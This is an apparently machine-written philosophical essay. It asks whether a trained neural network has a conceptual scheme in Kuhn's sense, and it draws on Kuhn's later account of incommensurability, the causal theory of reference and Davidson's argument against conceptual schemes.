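# Whether a trained neural network has a conceptual scheme in Kuhn's sense

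## What does it mean to ask whether a neural network has a conceptual scheme?

A conceptual scheme, as philosophers use the phrase, is a system of categories that organises experience or the world. The phrase suggests that there could be more than one such system, an idea that the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn put in its best-known form in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that scientists on either side of a revolution in their field sort nature differently and so partly talk past each other. Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image recognisers, also learn to sort things, from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Asking whether a network has a conceptual scheme means asking whether what it learns amounts to such a system, and whether two networks could differ in the way that Kuhn said two sciences can.

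Suppose one language model is trained only on astronomy books that put the earth at the centre of the universe, and another only on modern ones. Given the words "sun", "Mars" and "Earth", the first model groups the sun with Mars, while the second groups the earth with Mars. Perhaps both models have the same notion of a planet, a body that circles the sun, and the first has the facts wrong. Or perhaps they have different vocabularies, and "planet" means something different in each. In the old books, a planet is a body that wanders against the fixed stars. The sun does this, so grouping it with Mars is correct in that vocabulary.

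Which description is right matters in practice, because more observations ought to correct an error of fact but may do little about a difference of vocabulary. Both vocabularies can fit the same astronomical observations about equally well. Kuhn points out that Copernicus' theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's.

### How a network turns a word into a point

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) give the standard description in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. If a neuron receives the numbers x₁ to xₙ along connections with weights w₁ to wₙ, it adds up w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, usually with one further adjustable number, and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The list of outputs from all the neurons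 in a layer is the layer's activation vector for that input, and it becomes the input to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in the text.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss, over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the right answer is whatever token came next in the text, such as "be" after "To be or not to". Nobody supplies a definition of a planet. Developers then train chatbots further on sample conversations and on human rankings of their answers, which shifts the weights again. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the activation vector still changes with every input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language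 Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) therefore treats the weights as the location of a network's lasting ability to pick something out, although observers detect that ability through the activations.

A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the arithmetic of distance is the same. The representation space of a layer is the space of all the activation vectors that the layer can produce. Suppose, to keep things on paper, that each imaginary astronomy model has a layer with only two neurons, and that the three words land here:

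| Word | Older model | Modern model |
|---|---|---|
| sun | (4, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Mars | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Earth | (1, 5) | (4, 1) |

In the older model, the sun is at distance 1 from Mars and √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the earth. Mars and the earth are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, apart. In the modern model, the sun and the earth have swapped places, so Mars is now closer to the earth than to the sun.

Directions matter as well as distances. In the older model, points further to the right belong to things that wander among the stars, while in the modern one they belong to things that circle the sun. A direction or pattern like this, which responds to something describable in the input, is called a feature. Individual coordinates can't be compared between networks. Rotating the older model's three points a quarter-turn about the origin would change every coordinate but no distance, so we can't infer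 anything from the fact that Mars is at (5, 1) in both columns.

Features in working models are harder to find than this. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, even when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's. This is decent evidence that the feature helps determine the model's output. The claim that features in general are straight directions is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. Networks also seem to fit more features into a layer than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap a little, so a single neuron rarely stands for one thing. Many of the features may match no human concept.

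Where a model puts the word "planet" also depends on the layer and the sentence. An embedding is an activation vector that represents a word, a text or an image. A language model starts with a general-purpose embedding for each token, and its later layers revise this based on the surrounding words. For example, the embedding of "bank" moves towards the "riverbank" sense when "mud" and "fish" are nearby.

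### From representation to scheme

In 1962 Kuhn claimed that scientific communities on either side of a revolution work in incommensurable traditions. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many scientists rejected Newton's mechanics, for example, because it included an attraction between bodies without explaining it. They also give old words new meanings. Part of what Copernicus' opponents meant by "earth" was a fixed position, so a moving earth made no sense to them, and Copernicus had to change the meanings of both "earth" and "motion". Finally, they practise their trades "in different worlds", although what they look at has not changed. Kuhn admitted that he could not explain this phrase further. The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where it describes lengths that have no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square. *The Incommensurability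 of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Kuhn repeated for decades that incommensurable theories can still be compared.

A network needs much more than representations to have a conceptual scheme in anything like this sense. Engineers often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with something in the input, and every trained network has many such patterns. Philosophers usually require more. On the account Millière and Buckner set out, the pattern must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

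Researchers can check this for grammatical number, for example. They train a small classifier to predict from a language model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural, which tests whether the activations contain that information. They then erase the information and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, which tests whether the model uses it. Testing for error is harder because it requires a prior theory of what the pattern is supposed to track. With such a theory, researchers can examine a case where the model wrote a plural verb after a singular subject. If the classifier predicts "plural" there, and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, it is reasonable to conclude that the model misrepresented the subject's number.

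Even if a model passes all of these tests, it seems odd to call the distinction between singular and plural a conceptual scheme. A network without the distinction could acquire it and keep everything else it had learned. On Kuhn's account, by contrast, adopting the modern sense of "planet" means giving up the old grouping and many beliefs that depended on it. A scheme is a framework that could have a rival. Kuhn later developed this idea into a theory of the lexical taxonomy, the structured set of words a community shares for sorting things. That theory yields four conditions for a scheme in his sense.

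A framework must also be coherent, which a set of representations need not be. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move transcripts of the board game Othello, is the usual example of a network with an internal model of its subject. Classifiers can read the state of the board from its activations, and when experimenters edit those activations to flip a square, the network's next move becomes one that would be legal on the altered board. Yet later studies, which Millière and Buckner also review, suggest that the network relies on many local rules, some of which conflict. So a network can represent a domain and use that representation without having a coherent framework.

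### Where a scheme might be

Kuhn himself came close to raising the question about machines. *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (Kuhn 1974) describes a small boy who learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart during an afternoon at the zoo. His father points to birds, names them and corrects the boy's mistakes, but does not need to define any of the names. Kuhn guesses that the boy's visual processing changes, so that the length and curve of the neck count for more and birds that used to look alike fall into separate clusters.

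He then explains how to model this on a computer. The machine receives a stimulus as a string of n digits and applies a separate function to each. The n resulting numbers give the stimulus a position in what he calls a "quality space", where closer positions mean greater similarity. Different functions would produce different clusters. The machine can also learn the functions, provided that the stimuli can be clustered and someone tells it which ones belong together and which do not. Kuhn wrote that he was in the early stages of such an experiment. His model resembles a trained layer and its representation space, but it is simpler because each function takes only one digit, whereas a neuron combines all its inputs.

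The obvious reading of this model places the scheme in the machine's internal geometry. Two machines that cluster the same stimuli differently would then have different schemes, and researchers could measure the difference. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, the media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi defends a more ambitious view in the same spirit, that language models construct "a representational world within" rather than refer to the world outside. She was answering Shane Denson, who doubts in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that it is coherent to credit AI with separate worlds cut off from shared human experience. Denson draws on Donald Davidson's argument against the whole notion of a conceptual scheme. A more ordinary worry about the geometry is that some of a network's clusters may have no effect on what it does.

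Someone might instead look for the scheme in how the model uses words, such as which things it calls planets, what it infers about them, and which questions about them it treats as sensible. This approach draws on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word's meaning lies in its inferential links to other words. Piantadosi and Hill, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that language models learn such roles because text is full of evidence about them. Critics reply that a statistical association between words may only imitate an inference. Whoever is right, a model's use of words and its internal geometry can vary independently. Two models with very different internal distances might produce the same sentences about planets, and a single model with fixed weights can, if asked, write as a follower of Ptolemy in one conversation and of Copernicus in the next.

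The remaining candidate is the community whose texts the model learned from. Kuhn's work supports this choice, because he defines a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community, and only they, share. The boy at the zoo learns a way of sorting birds that his elders had already found to work. Kuhn also describes herbaria, the botanists' collections of dried plants, as storehouses of standard examples, and nobody supposes that a herbarium has a taxonomy apart from the botanists'. A language model could likewise have no taxonomy apart from its community's. Some philosophers of language would accept this. They think a name refers to its object through a chain of use running back to the people who introduced it, and Mandelkern and Linzen have argued that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. But it is hard to say which community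 this would be, because a modern language model learns from trillions of words by people who disagreed about a great deal.

Evidence about one of these candidates may reveal little about the others. Distances between embeddings are mainly evidence about the geometry, and two networks could have nearly matching clusters even though the writers they learned from used a key word for different things. A chatbot's answers are evidence about its use of words, but they may reflect its later training on conversations as much as its original training text. Researchers can study the community by varying it, for instance by training a model only on books from before a certain date, and seeing how the geometry and the use of words change.

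### Understanding and consciousness

Whether a neural network has a conceptual scheme is a different question from whether it understands anything, though people often mistake the first for the second. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes five positions on the second question. They differ over whether the underlying model or only the finished chatbot has semantics, whether that semantics is inferential or referential, and what would give the words their reference.

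Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding in language models: features that unify the many appearances of one thing, links between features that amount to knowledge of facts, and compact procedures that replace a stock of memorised cases. Someone could accept all three without taking a view on conceptual schemes, because none of them requires that there be a rival way to sort things.

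Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, this undermines the view that a model's scheme lies in its use of words, since meaningless strings do not classify anything. The argument does not affect the scheme of the community that produced the training texts, because those writers meant what they wrote. It also does not directly bear on the geometry of the model's representations, though it makes it harder to say that a cluster near the word "planet" is about planets.

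Consciousness is easier to set aside. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. For most purposes, questions about schemes don't depend on consciousness anyway. But in the 1969 postscript to his book, Kuhn explained his talk of different worlds through sensation. He wrote that two people standing in the same spot receive the same stimuli but need not have the same sensations, and that groups whose sensations differ systematically in some sense live in different worlds. Read strictly, this rules out anything that has no sensations. Kuhn was less strict when he described his own machine, calling a string of numbers a "datum", his term for a person's sensory response. His later work moved away from perception and towards how vocabularies classify kinds of things, and we can ask whether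 that version of the claim applies to a network without first deciding whether the network senses anything.

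## What did Kuhn come to mean by incommensurability?

In 1962 Kuhn used incommensurability broadly, to cover differences in problems, meanings and ways of seeing the world. By the 1990s he had narrowed it to a mismatch between two ways of sorting things into kinds. The later notion is more useful for asking about networks because Kuhn explained fairly exactly what has to differ.

### From paradigms to taxonomies

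After *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn gradually narrowed incommensurability to differences of meaning. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) describes a transitional period, beginning around 1970, in which Kuhn compared these differences with a thesis of the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine held that several translation manuals could contradict each other and still fit everything that speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. As Sankey points out, the comparison was misleading. If Quine is right, there is no fact about meaning for a translator to get wrong, whereas Kuhn thought that translations of old science lose part of what it actually meant.

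Kuhn gave a clearer version in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983). In this version, two theories are incommensurable if there is no language into which both can be translated "without residue or loss". The failure is also local, affecting only a small cluster of terms. His example is eighteenth-century chemistry, which explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. Most of the words in chemistry books from that period still mean what they meant then. But "phlogiston", "element" and "principle" had senses that chemists have since given up, and each of these words helps to explain the others. A modern chemist can often work out what an old author was referring to on a particular page. To say in general what "phlogiston" meant, though, she would need the old sense of "principle", and to explain that she would need the rest of the cluster.

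Kuhn claimed that he had meant this local version all along. Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, replies that the book's examples make no sense without it. For instance, Lavoisier suspected that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere long before he helped discover oxygen, and the discovery answered his question. So the words he used to ask it must have survived the revolution. This is good evidence of what Kuhn's examples require, but it doesn't show that he saw the point clearly in 1962.

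A change of meaning is not enough to make a word untranslatable, as Sankey also notes. If two words merely swapped meanings, a translator could swap them back, and a phrase can often replace a word that has no single equivalent. Kuhn therefore had to explain why a modern chemist can't add "phlogiston" to her dictionary, with as long a definition as it needs. He gave up the requirement of a common language as too broad and looked for the obstacle in one part of language, its system of classification. *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability* (Wang, 2002) dates this change to after 1987.

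### Kinds that may not overlap

In *The Road Since Structure*, his 1990 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn restricts incommensurability to kind terms. These are words for sorts of thing, which may be natural ("gold"), manufactured or social. In English they are roughly the nouns that take "a" or "an", either alone ("a planet") or inside a phrase ("a gold ring"). A community's kind terms together make up its lexical taxonomy.

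Kuhn's no-overlap principle for kind terms says that two kinds may not share members unless one is a species of the other. All dogs are mammals, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. Kuhn imagines people coming across a dog that is also a cat or, more realistically, a creature like the duck-billed platypus, which has fur and feeds its young on milk but lays eggs. People who took it for granted that no such animal could exist would have to redesign part of their taxonomy, for example by giving up the idea that mammals bear live young, because adding a new word would not be enough.

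The reason for the principle is that kind terms carry expectations. In a 1993 paper that McDowell quotes, Kuhn says that anyone who knows a kind term knows some generalisations about its members and is ready to look for more. He calls such terms projectible. Some of the generalisations allow exceptions. For example, liquids expand when heated, but water between 0 and 4 degrees centigrade does not. Others, such as Boyle's law for gases, are meant to hold without exception. If two kinds with different generalisations overlapped, both sets would apply to any object in the overlap, and they might conflict.

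The word "planet" shows how this blocks translation. Ptolemaic astronomers counted seven planets: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus took the sun and moon off the list and added the earth, which leaves six. Five bodies are on both lists, so the two kinds overlap, unlike dogs and cats. But neither kind includes the other in the way that mammals include dogs.

Suppose a modern astronomer tries to keep both kinds by calling the old one "wanderer". Mars should then resemble the earth and differ from the sun because it is a planet, but do the opposite because it is a wanderer. She can still list the seven bodies, or describe them as the ones that visibly move against the fixed stars. McDowell allows that an expression that picks out the same bodies is a good translation in that respect. But the description no longer works as a kind term, because nobody who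 accepts modern astronomy expects the seven to have much else in common. Kuhn concludes that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" has no equivalent in the Ptolemaic taxonomy, and that it differs from "planets travel around the earth" in more than the facts it states.

Taken literally, however, the no-overlap principle does not hold in working science. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points to the periodic table. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into families, the columns of the table. Both divisions support serious generalisations, yet they cut across each other. One column, for example, includes nitrogen, a nonmetal, arsenic, a semimetal, and bismuth, a metal. Biologists likewise use "female", "mammal" and "carnivore", and any two of these overlap without either containing the other.

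McDonough's remedy is to let kinds overlap within a taxonomy and forbid overlap only between rival taxonomies. The two senses of "planet" still clash under this rule, but it no longer explains why. If chemists can use kinds that overlap, it is hard to see why astronomers could not accept Ptolemy's planets alongside Copernicus'. A smaller repair is to apply the no-overlap principle only within a contrast set, a group of kinds that compete to classify the same things. An animal can be both female and a carnivore because those terms don't compete, whereas "mammal" and "reptile" do. The two senses of "planet" still clash on this version because both are used to say what sort of heavenly body something is. This repair looks better, but it requires deciding which kinds compete, and Kuhn left no procedure for doing so.

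### Learning kinds together

Contrast sets also explain how people learn a kind term without a definition. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, a boy at the zoo hears his father name swans, geese and ducks, and must then apply those names to birds he hasn't seen. Swans alone would not teach him which birds not to call swans, because any bird resembles a swan in some way. He learns the three names together, using examples of each kind to learn the limits of the others.

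Kuhn developed this idea in *The Plurality of Worlds*, his unfinished book, published in 2022 after his death. In a passage that McDowell quotes, he says that the learner acquires a measure of similarity rather than a list of features. This measure groups the members of each kind into a cluster and leaves empty space between the clusters. Kuhn thought the theory closest to his own was prototype theory, associated with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, on which people classify a thing by its distance from a typical example. But he thought that it ignores the distances between kinds.

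So two people can share a taxonomy without using the same criteria. Suppose one visitor to the zoo recognises swans by their long necks and another by their white feathers. If every swan there is white and long-necked, they will agree about every bird. Kuhn says that the members of a group need lexicons with the same structure, not identical lexicons. The structure consists of the kinds and the relations between them. In terms of the computer model he described in 1974, two machines could apply different functions to their input and still share a structure, as long as they clustered the same things together and arranged the clusters alike. Differences in criteria cause no trouble while people meet only what they expect, but the two visitors may disagree about whether a black swan is a swan.

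Kuhn also says in the 1990 address that "conceptual scheme" might be a better name for a lexical taxonomy, apparently with Davidson's attack on the idea in mind. By this he means "a particular operating mode of a mental module prerequisite to having beliefs", rather than a set of beliefs. The module makes certain beliefs possible and limits which ones a creature can have. He supposes that some module of this sort existed before language and that animals have one. This makes it easier to ask whether a network has a conceptual scheme, since a network might sort things without talking about them. But he also holds that the shared structure characterises a community and is more abstract than anything in one member's head. A single network that sorts birds into three clusters therefore has at most the counterpart of one person's lexicon, and we have to compare it with others to find out whether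 it shares a taxonomy with them.

### Learning a language without being able to translate it

Kuhn was a historian and claimed to understand a good deal of old science, which might seem impossible if a taxonomy can't include the kinds of its rival. McDonough recounts that when Kuhn first read Aristotle's physics, his training in Newtonian mechanics made Aristotle look like a dreadful physicist who made one blunder after another. Later Kuhn learned to think a little like an Aristotelian, and most of the apparent blunders disappeared.

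Kuhn's explanation is that learning a language and translating it are different abilities. In the 1983 paper, he defines translation as replacing the words of a text with words from an existing language that stays the same throughout. A historian who learns what "phlogiston" or "planet" used to mean has acquired a second set of kinds. She can use either set, but not both in one sentence. Kuhn says this process produces "bilinguals, not translators", and a bilingual must always remember which community she is talking to.

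Kuhn borrows an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French speakers divide floor coverings into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on, and none of these matches the English "mat". Whenever "the cat sat on the mat" is true, some French sentence describes the same cat in the same place, but no single French sentence is true in all of those situations and only those. The example is simple but rather weak, because if French speakers borrowed the word "mat", they would have some untidy overlaps but no conflicting laws of nature. "Planet" is a better example because astronomers had many expectations about anything they called a planet.

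Learning the other language also requires the two taxonomies to agree about most things. Kuhn insists that the changes are never vast, since otherwise a learner would have nowhere to start. Ptolemy and Copernicus, for example, both had stars, nights and calendars. If two taxonomies had nothing in common, nobody could tell where they conflicted, so they would not be a more extreme case of incommensurability in this sense.

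Wang thinks that Kuhn should not have relied on translation, because people can communicate without it and can fail to communicate even with it. He builds instead on another remark in the 1990 address, that we have to settle whether a statement is a candidate for being true or false before we can ask which it is, and that whether it is a candidate depends on the taxonomy. In Wang's reconstruction, two theories are incommensurable when central statements of one are neither true nor false from the standpoint of the other. For Newton, two events either happened at the same time or did not. In relativity, the order of some distant events depends on the coordinate system, so the same question has no answer until someone specifies one. The planet case fits less well, because a Copernican would surely say that "planets travel around the earth" is false. To defend the reconstruction, Wang would have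 to add that the Copernican is denying a different statement that uses the same words.

### Does shared reference remove the problem?

Many philosophers think that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's causal theory of reference makes incommensurability impossible. On this theory, people fix what a word refers to by applying it to samples, and later speakers inherit the reference however mistaken their beliefs are. So alchemists were referring to gold, despite their strange ideas about it. If "planet" works in the same way, Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about the same things. Sankey defends a version of this argument in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* (2018), which McDowell quotes at length. Sankey argues that when the terms of two theories refer to the same things, or to overlapping groups of things, one theory's claims about the world can agree or conflict with the other's, so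 we can compare them.

Kuhn accepted much of this. He thought the causal theory was excellent at tracing individual bodies, such as the sun and the earth, through the Copernican revolution, but that it couldn't do the same for the kind *planet*. Pointing to one example can fix what a name refers to, but isn't enough to fix what a kind term refers to. If a teacher points to the deflected needle of a galvanometer, an instrument for detecting electric current, and says that electric charge caused the deflection, the pupil still won't know what to call the cause of a lightning flash. Gravity or a bar magnet could also have moved the needle. The pupil needs several examples, including examples of other things, so learning one kind involves neighbouring kinds from the start.

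Scientists can also attach an old word to a new kind, which Kuhn calls redubbing. Chemists did not redub "gold" when they discovered that gold has atomic number 79, since people picked out more or less the same samples before and after. They did redub "water", which in 1750 they counted as an element that was essentially liquid. Today we say that water is H₂O, which includes ice and steam. H₂O could name a chemical kind only after chemists in the 1780s stopped treating solid, liquid and gas as chemical distinctions. McDowell concludes that the causal theory does not rule out incommensurability on its own. Someone also has to show, in each case, that no redubbing took place.

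McDowell also disputes Sankey's view that Kuhn assumed descriptions fix what words refer to, so that new descriptions bring new referents. McDowell argues that Kuhn never made this assumption, and did not hold the causal theory of reference as a general account either. On McDowell's reading, people use a whole group of terms to sort things and solve problems, and that use settles both what the terms mean and what they refer to. If this is right, incommensurability concerns the sorting itself, and the definitions people would give if asked matter little.

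This answers the objection that reference must stay constant, but much of Sankey's point about comparison still holds. Both astronomers can predict where Mars will appear next month and then look. Kuhn denied only that we can put two statements containing mismatched terms side by side in one language and test both against the same observation. So Kuhn and Sankey are closer on comparison than the title of Sankey's paper suggests.

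Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, asks what argument there is for the thesis. He observes that a word can refer to different things in two classifications without any conflict between them. For a zoologist a "kid" is a young goat, and for most people it is a child. Kuhn could agree, because no child is a young goat, so one taxonomy can hold both kinds if it has a word for each. "Planet" is different because the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds overlap in five bodies, so one taxonomy can't hold both. Mizrahi has refuted the inference from any change of reference to incommensurability, but Kuhn's later account doesn't need that inference.

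Mizrahi's remarks on phlogiston are harder to answer. He says chemists could have kept phlogiston and added oxygen, holding that a heated metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen. This would even have explained why the residue weighs more than the metal did. McDowell presents Kuhn as replying that anyone who adds phlogiston to modern chemistry changes what it is to be an element. But Mizrahi is adding oxygen to the old chemistry. McDowell states that oxygen could have no place there, but to establish this he would need to show which of the old kinds it would cut across.

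Mizrahi also distinguishes what speakers use a word to refer to from what the word refers to in their language. Lists of what astronomers called planets are evidence only of the first. Perhaps "planet" always referred to bodies like Mars, whatever those turned out to be, and the Ptolemaic astronomers misapplied it to the sun. Kuhn's account of learning suggests a reply. If pupils learned the word from examples that included the sun and moon as well as Mars, it is unclear why Mars should settle the meaning and the sun should not. This reply seems plausible for "planet", but it assumes that examples and contrasts fix what a kind term refers to, which is part of what Kuhn's critics dispute.

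Mizrahi also objects to generalising from a few favourite episodes. In the seventeenth century William Harvey overturned the old theory of how blood moves, yet he looked for connections between arteries and veins that followers of Galen, the ancient authority on medicine, had already described. Marcello Malpighi found such connections under a microscope after Harvey's death. The new theory took over an old concept without trouble. This is a good reason not to say that scientific change is usually incommensurable, but it gives us no reason to doubt that two taxonomies can be incommensurable. We need only that possibility to ask whether a network has such a taxonomy.

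### Four conditions for a scheme

Kuhn never wrote down a test for having a lexical taxonomy, but his account implies four conditions. With the no-overlap principle limited to contrast sets, they are these:

1. The kinds are exclusive or nested. Two kinds in the same contrast set have no members in common unless one contains the other.
2. The kinds are interdependent. Where one ends depends on which others lie next to it, so moving one boundary affects its neighbours.
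3. The kinds project to new cases. Anyone who places a new thing in a kind gains expectations about it, beyond the features that led her to place it there.
4. There could be a rival that cannot be added. Another taxonomy of the same things would have kinds that cut across these, and a combined taxonomy would no longer have exclusive or nested kinds.

Many useful ways of sorting fail at least one of the conditions. The sections of an alphabetical card index are exclusive and nested, but they don't project, because we can infer almost nothing else about a person whose surname begins with M. A list of properties such as "red", "heavy" and "made of metal" may support many expectations, but the properties overlap, and we can add "magnetic" without changing the others. The Ptolemaic system of heavenly bodies, the rival of the Copernican system, meets all four conditions. No planet was a fixed star,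 the contrast with fixed stars helped define what a planet was, and an astronomer who found a new planet would have expected it to circle the earth.

A conceptual scheme can have a rival only if it limits how its kinds can overlap. A system without such a limit can always add another way of sorting the same things, so no other classification would be a rival to it. A network that stored every new classification as another independent feature would therefore have no scheme in Kuhn's sense, however many concepts it had learned.

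## Does Davidson's argument rule out conceptual schemes, for people or for networks?

A conceptual scheme in Kuhn's sense must have a possible rival, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can make sense of a rival. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives the best-known argument for this doubt. If he is right, no person or network could meet the four conditions.

Davidson's targets include Kuhn, Quine and the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that speakers of Hopi and of English organise experience differently. All three rely on the metaphor of different points of view. Davidson argues that two points of view can differ only if both have a place on the same map, and that a shared map means they can't be as far apart as the metaphor suggests. He also points out that Whorf explains in English what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn uses the language from after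 a scientific revolution to describe the science before it.

### Schemes as languages

Davidson first needs a way to tell when two people have different schemes, so he ties schemes to languages. People with different schemes must speak different languages, but speakers of different languages may share a scheme if someone can translate one language into the other. A scheme is then a set of intertranslatable languages. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to imagine a mind with its own categories using a language with another structure, and ask which one controlled the other.

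On this view, two people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. It fails totally if no significant range of sentences in one language has a translation in the other, and partially if only some sentences do.

There is a quick argument that no language is completely untranslatable. If explorers recorded a sea creature's calls for decades and never translated one, their failure would be some evidence that the calls are an untranslatable language, but equally good evidence that the calls are not a language. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs a fuller argument, since otherwise he would simply be defining a language as something we can translate.

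Davidson also considers a way round his argument. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. We would have only our own translation of what they told us, and if they claimed to understand something we found wholly unintelligible, we should wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

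### Organising and fitting

Someone who believes in untranslatable schemes therefore needs another way to recognise a language. The usual suggestion is to recognise it by its relation to something outside all languages, either the world or experience. Davidson calls this the dualism of scheme and content, a division between an organising system and what it organises. He finds two kinds of metaphor for the relation, one in which schemes organise their content and another in which they fit it.

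Organising makes sense only for things that are already separate. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. If a language organises nature, nature already consists of distinct objects, and we must be able to pick them out to say how the language organises them. The same problem arises for experience. If it comes in pieces, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, we have already divided it up in a familiar way. *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg 2012) describes the difficulty as a requirement that the content be both organised and unorganised before the scheme is applied.

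Fitting applies to whole sentences and theories. A theory fits experience if the evidence supports it. A false theory may fit all the evidence available so far, so Davidson takes the claim to concern all possible evidence. He then argues that fitting all possible evidence adds nothing to being true. A scheme different from ours would therefore be a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate.

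Whether the idea of true but untranslatable sentences makes sense depends on whether we understand truth apart from translation. Davidson thinks we don't, and appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this one for every sentence: "La nieve es blanca" is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the Spanish sentence into English. If Tarski's account of truth is the best we have, we have little idea what it would mean for an untranslatable sentence to be true.

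This argument is not conclusive. Tarski's requirement applies to theories that we can state, and arguably some sentences are true even though we can't state their truth conditions. Goldberg adds that there may be relations between scheme and content other than organising and fitting. He thinks Davidson doesn't need this argument, though, because if we could never recognise a partial failure of translation, we could not recognise a total one either.

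### Partial failure and charity

Kuhn's late view concerns only local failures of translation, so most of the argument so far does not apply to it. Davidson allows for such failures. In his closet example, he says one language may have a simple predicate that nothing in another language matches. We can be clear about such breakdowns when they are "local enough", because successful translation around them makes the failure intelligible. Kuhn similarly insisted that a learner needs common ground.

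They disagree about what the breakdown is evidence of. Davidson imagines a friend who sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place. The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other. If he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We hear only the sentence, which depends both on what he believes and on what he means by his words.

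Davidson uses "radical interpretation" to mean working out what speakers mean and believe without assuming either beforehand. The interpreter starts by finding out which sentences the speakers hold true and in which circumstances. This alone doesn't tell her what the sentences mean or what beliefs they express. To work that out, she has to assume that the speakers are right about most things, by her own standards, and match each sentence with the conditions under which they hold it true. This assumption is called the principle of charity.

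In Goldberg's later formulation of the principle of charity, we assume that a speaker believes roughly what we would believe in her place, in basic cases where what people say varies with their surroundings. If she says "La nieve es blanca" when there is white snow around and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that snow is white. It is also correct that her sentence is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green, but this doesn't help us understand her. Under the principle of charity, we prefer the interpretation that connects her words to the snow.

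The method allows for disagreement as long as people agree about a good deal else. But we can't use it to determine whether a particular disagreement is about the facts or the words. We can translate the friend's "yawl" as "yawl" and say that he is wrong, or translate it as "ketch" and say that he is right. Davidson holds that, in general, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs. He concludes that the idea of rival schemes makes no more sense when translation fails partly than when it fails completely.

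Davidson thinks that if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say that they are the same either, so he does not conclude that everyone shares a single scheme. Goldberg finds this suspicious. Even if all languages can be translated into one another, we can still contrast them with noises that are not language, so it is unclear why the languages should not together count as one scheme. Davidson later answered that we have no idea what a second scheme would be, so it is better not to speak of a single one either. This answer is fair for a scheme in Kuhn's sense, because the fourth condition requires a possible rival.

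Davidson's point about facts and words applies to the two imaginary astronomy models. If the older model outputs "the sun is a planet", that sentence alone doesn't show whether the models disagree about the facts or use "planet" differently. A larger set of sentences is more informative. Astronomers who accepted Uranus as a planet in the 1780s added a member to a kind without changing related kinds. When Copernicus counted the earth as a planet, astronomers also had to stop counting the sun and the moon as planets and find another term for the moon.

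Copernicus's change clearly affected more of the taxonomy, and we can say so without deciding whether it was a change of meaning or of belief. Davidson might reply that the two cases differ only in degree, but we can still look for a difference of degree. The four conditions concern how kinds overlap, depend on each other and support expectations, and none of them requires a sharp line between what a word means and what people believe. Davidson's argument does weaken part of Kuhn's view. Kuhn thought that old and new statements about planets differ in more than the facts they state, and Davidson gives us a reason to doubt that we can always separate this further difference from a difference over the facts.

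### Does interpreting require translating?

Kuhn introduced the distinction between interpreting and translating in 1983, partly to answer Davidson (Melogno 2020). An interpreter may learn a word without having an equivalent for it.

Quine's example of "gavagai", a word that speakers of an unknown language say when a rabbit runs by, illustrates the reply. Rivera-Novoa (2020), in *Inconmensurabilidad, intraducibilidad e intensionalidad*, explains that, for Kuhn, a linguist can learn "gavagai" the way children learn "red" or "mummy", without having to find an English word that refers to the same thing. If so, partial failures of translation would be possible even if Davidson is right that we can interpret any language.

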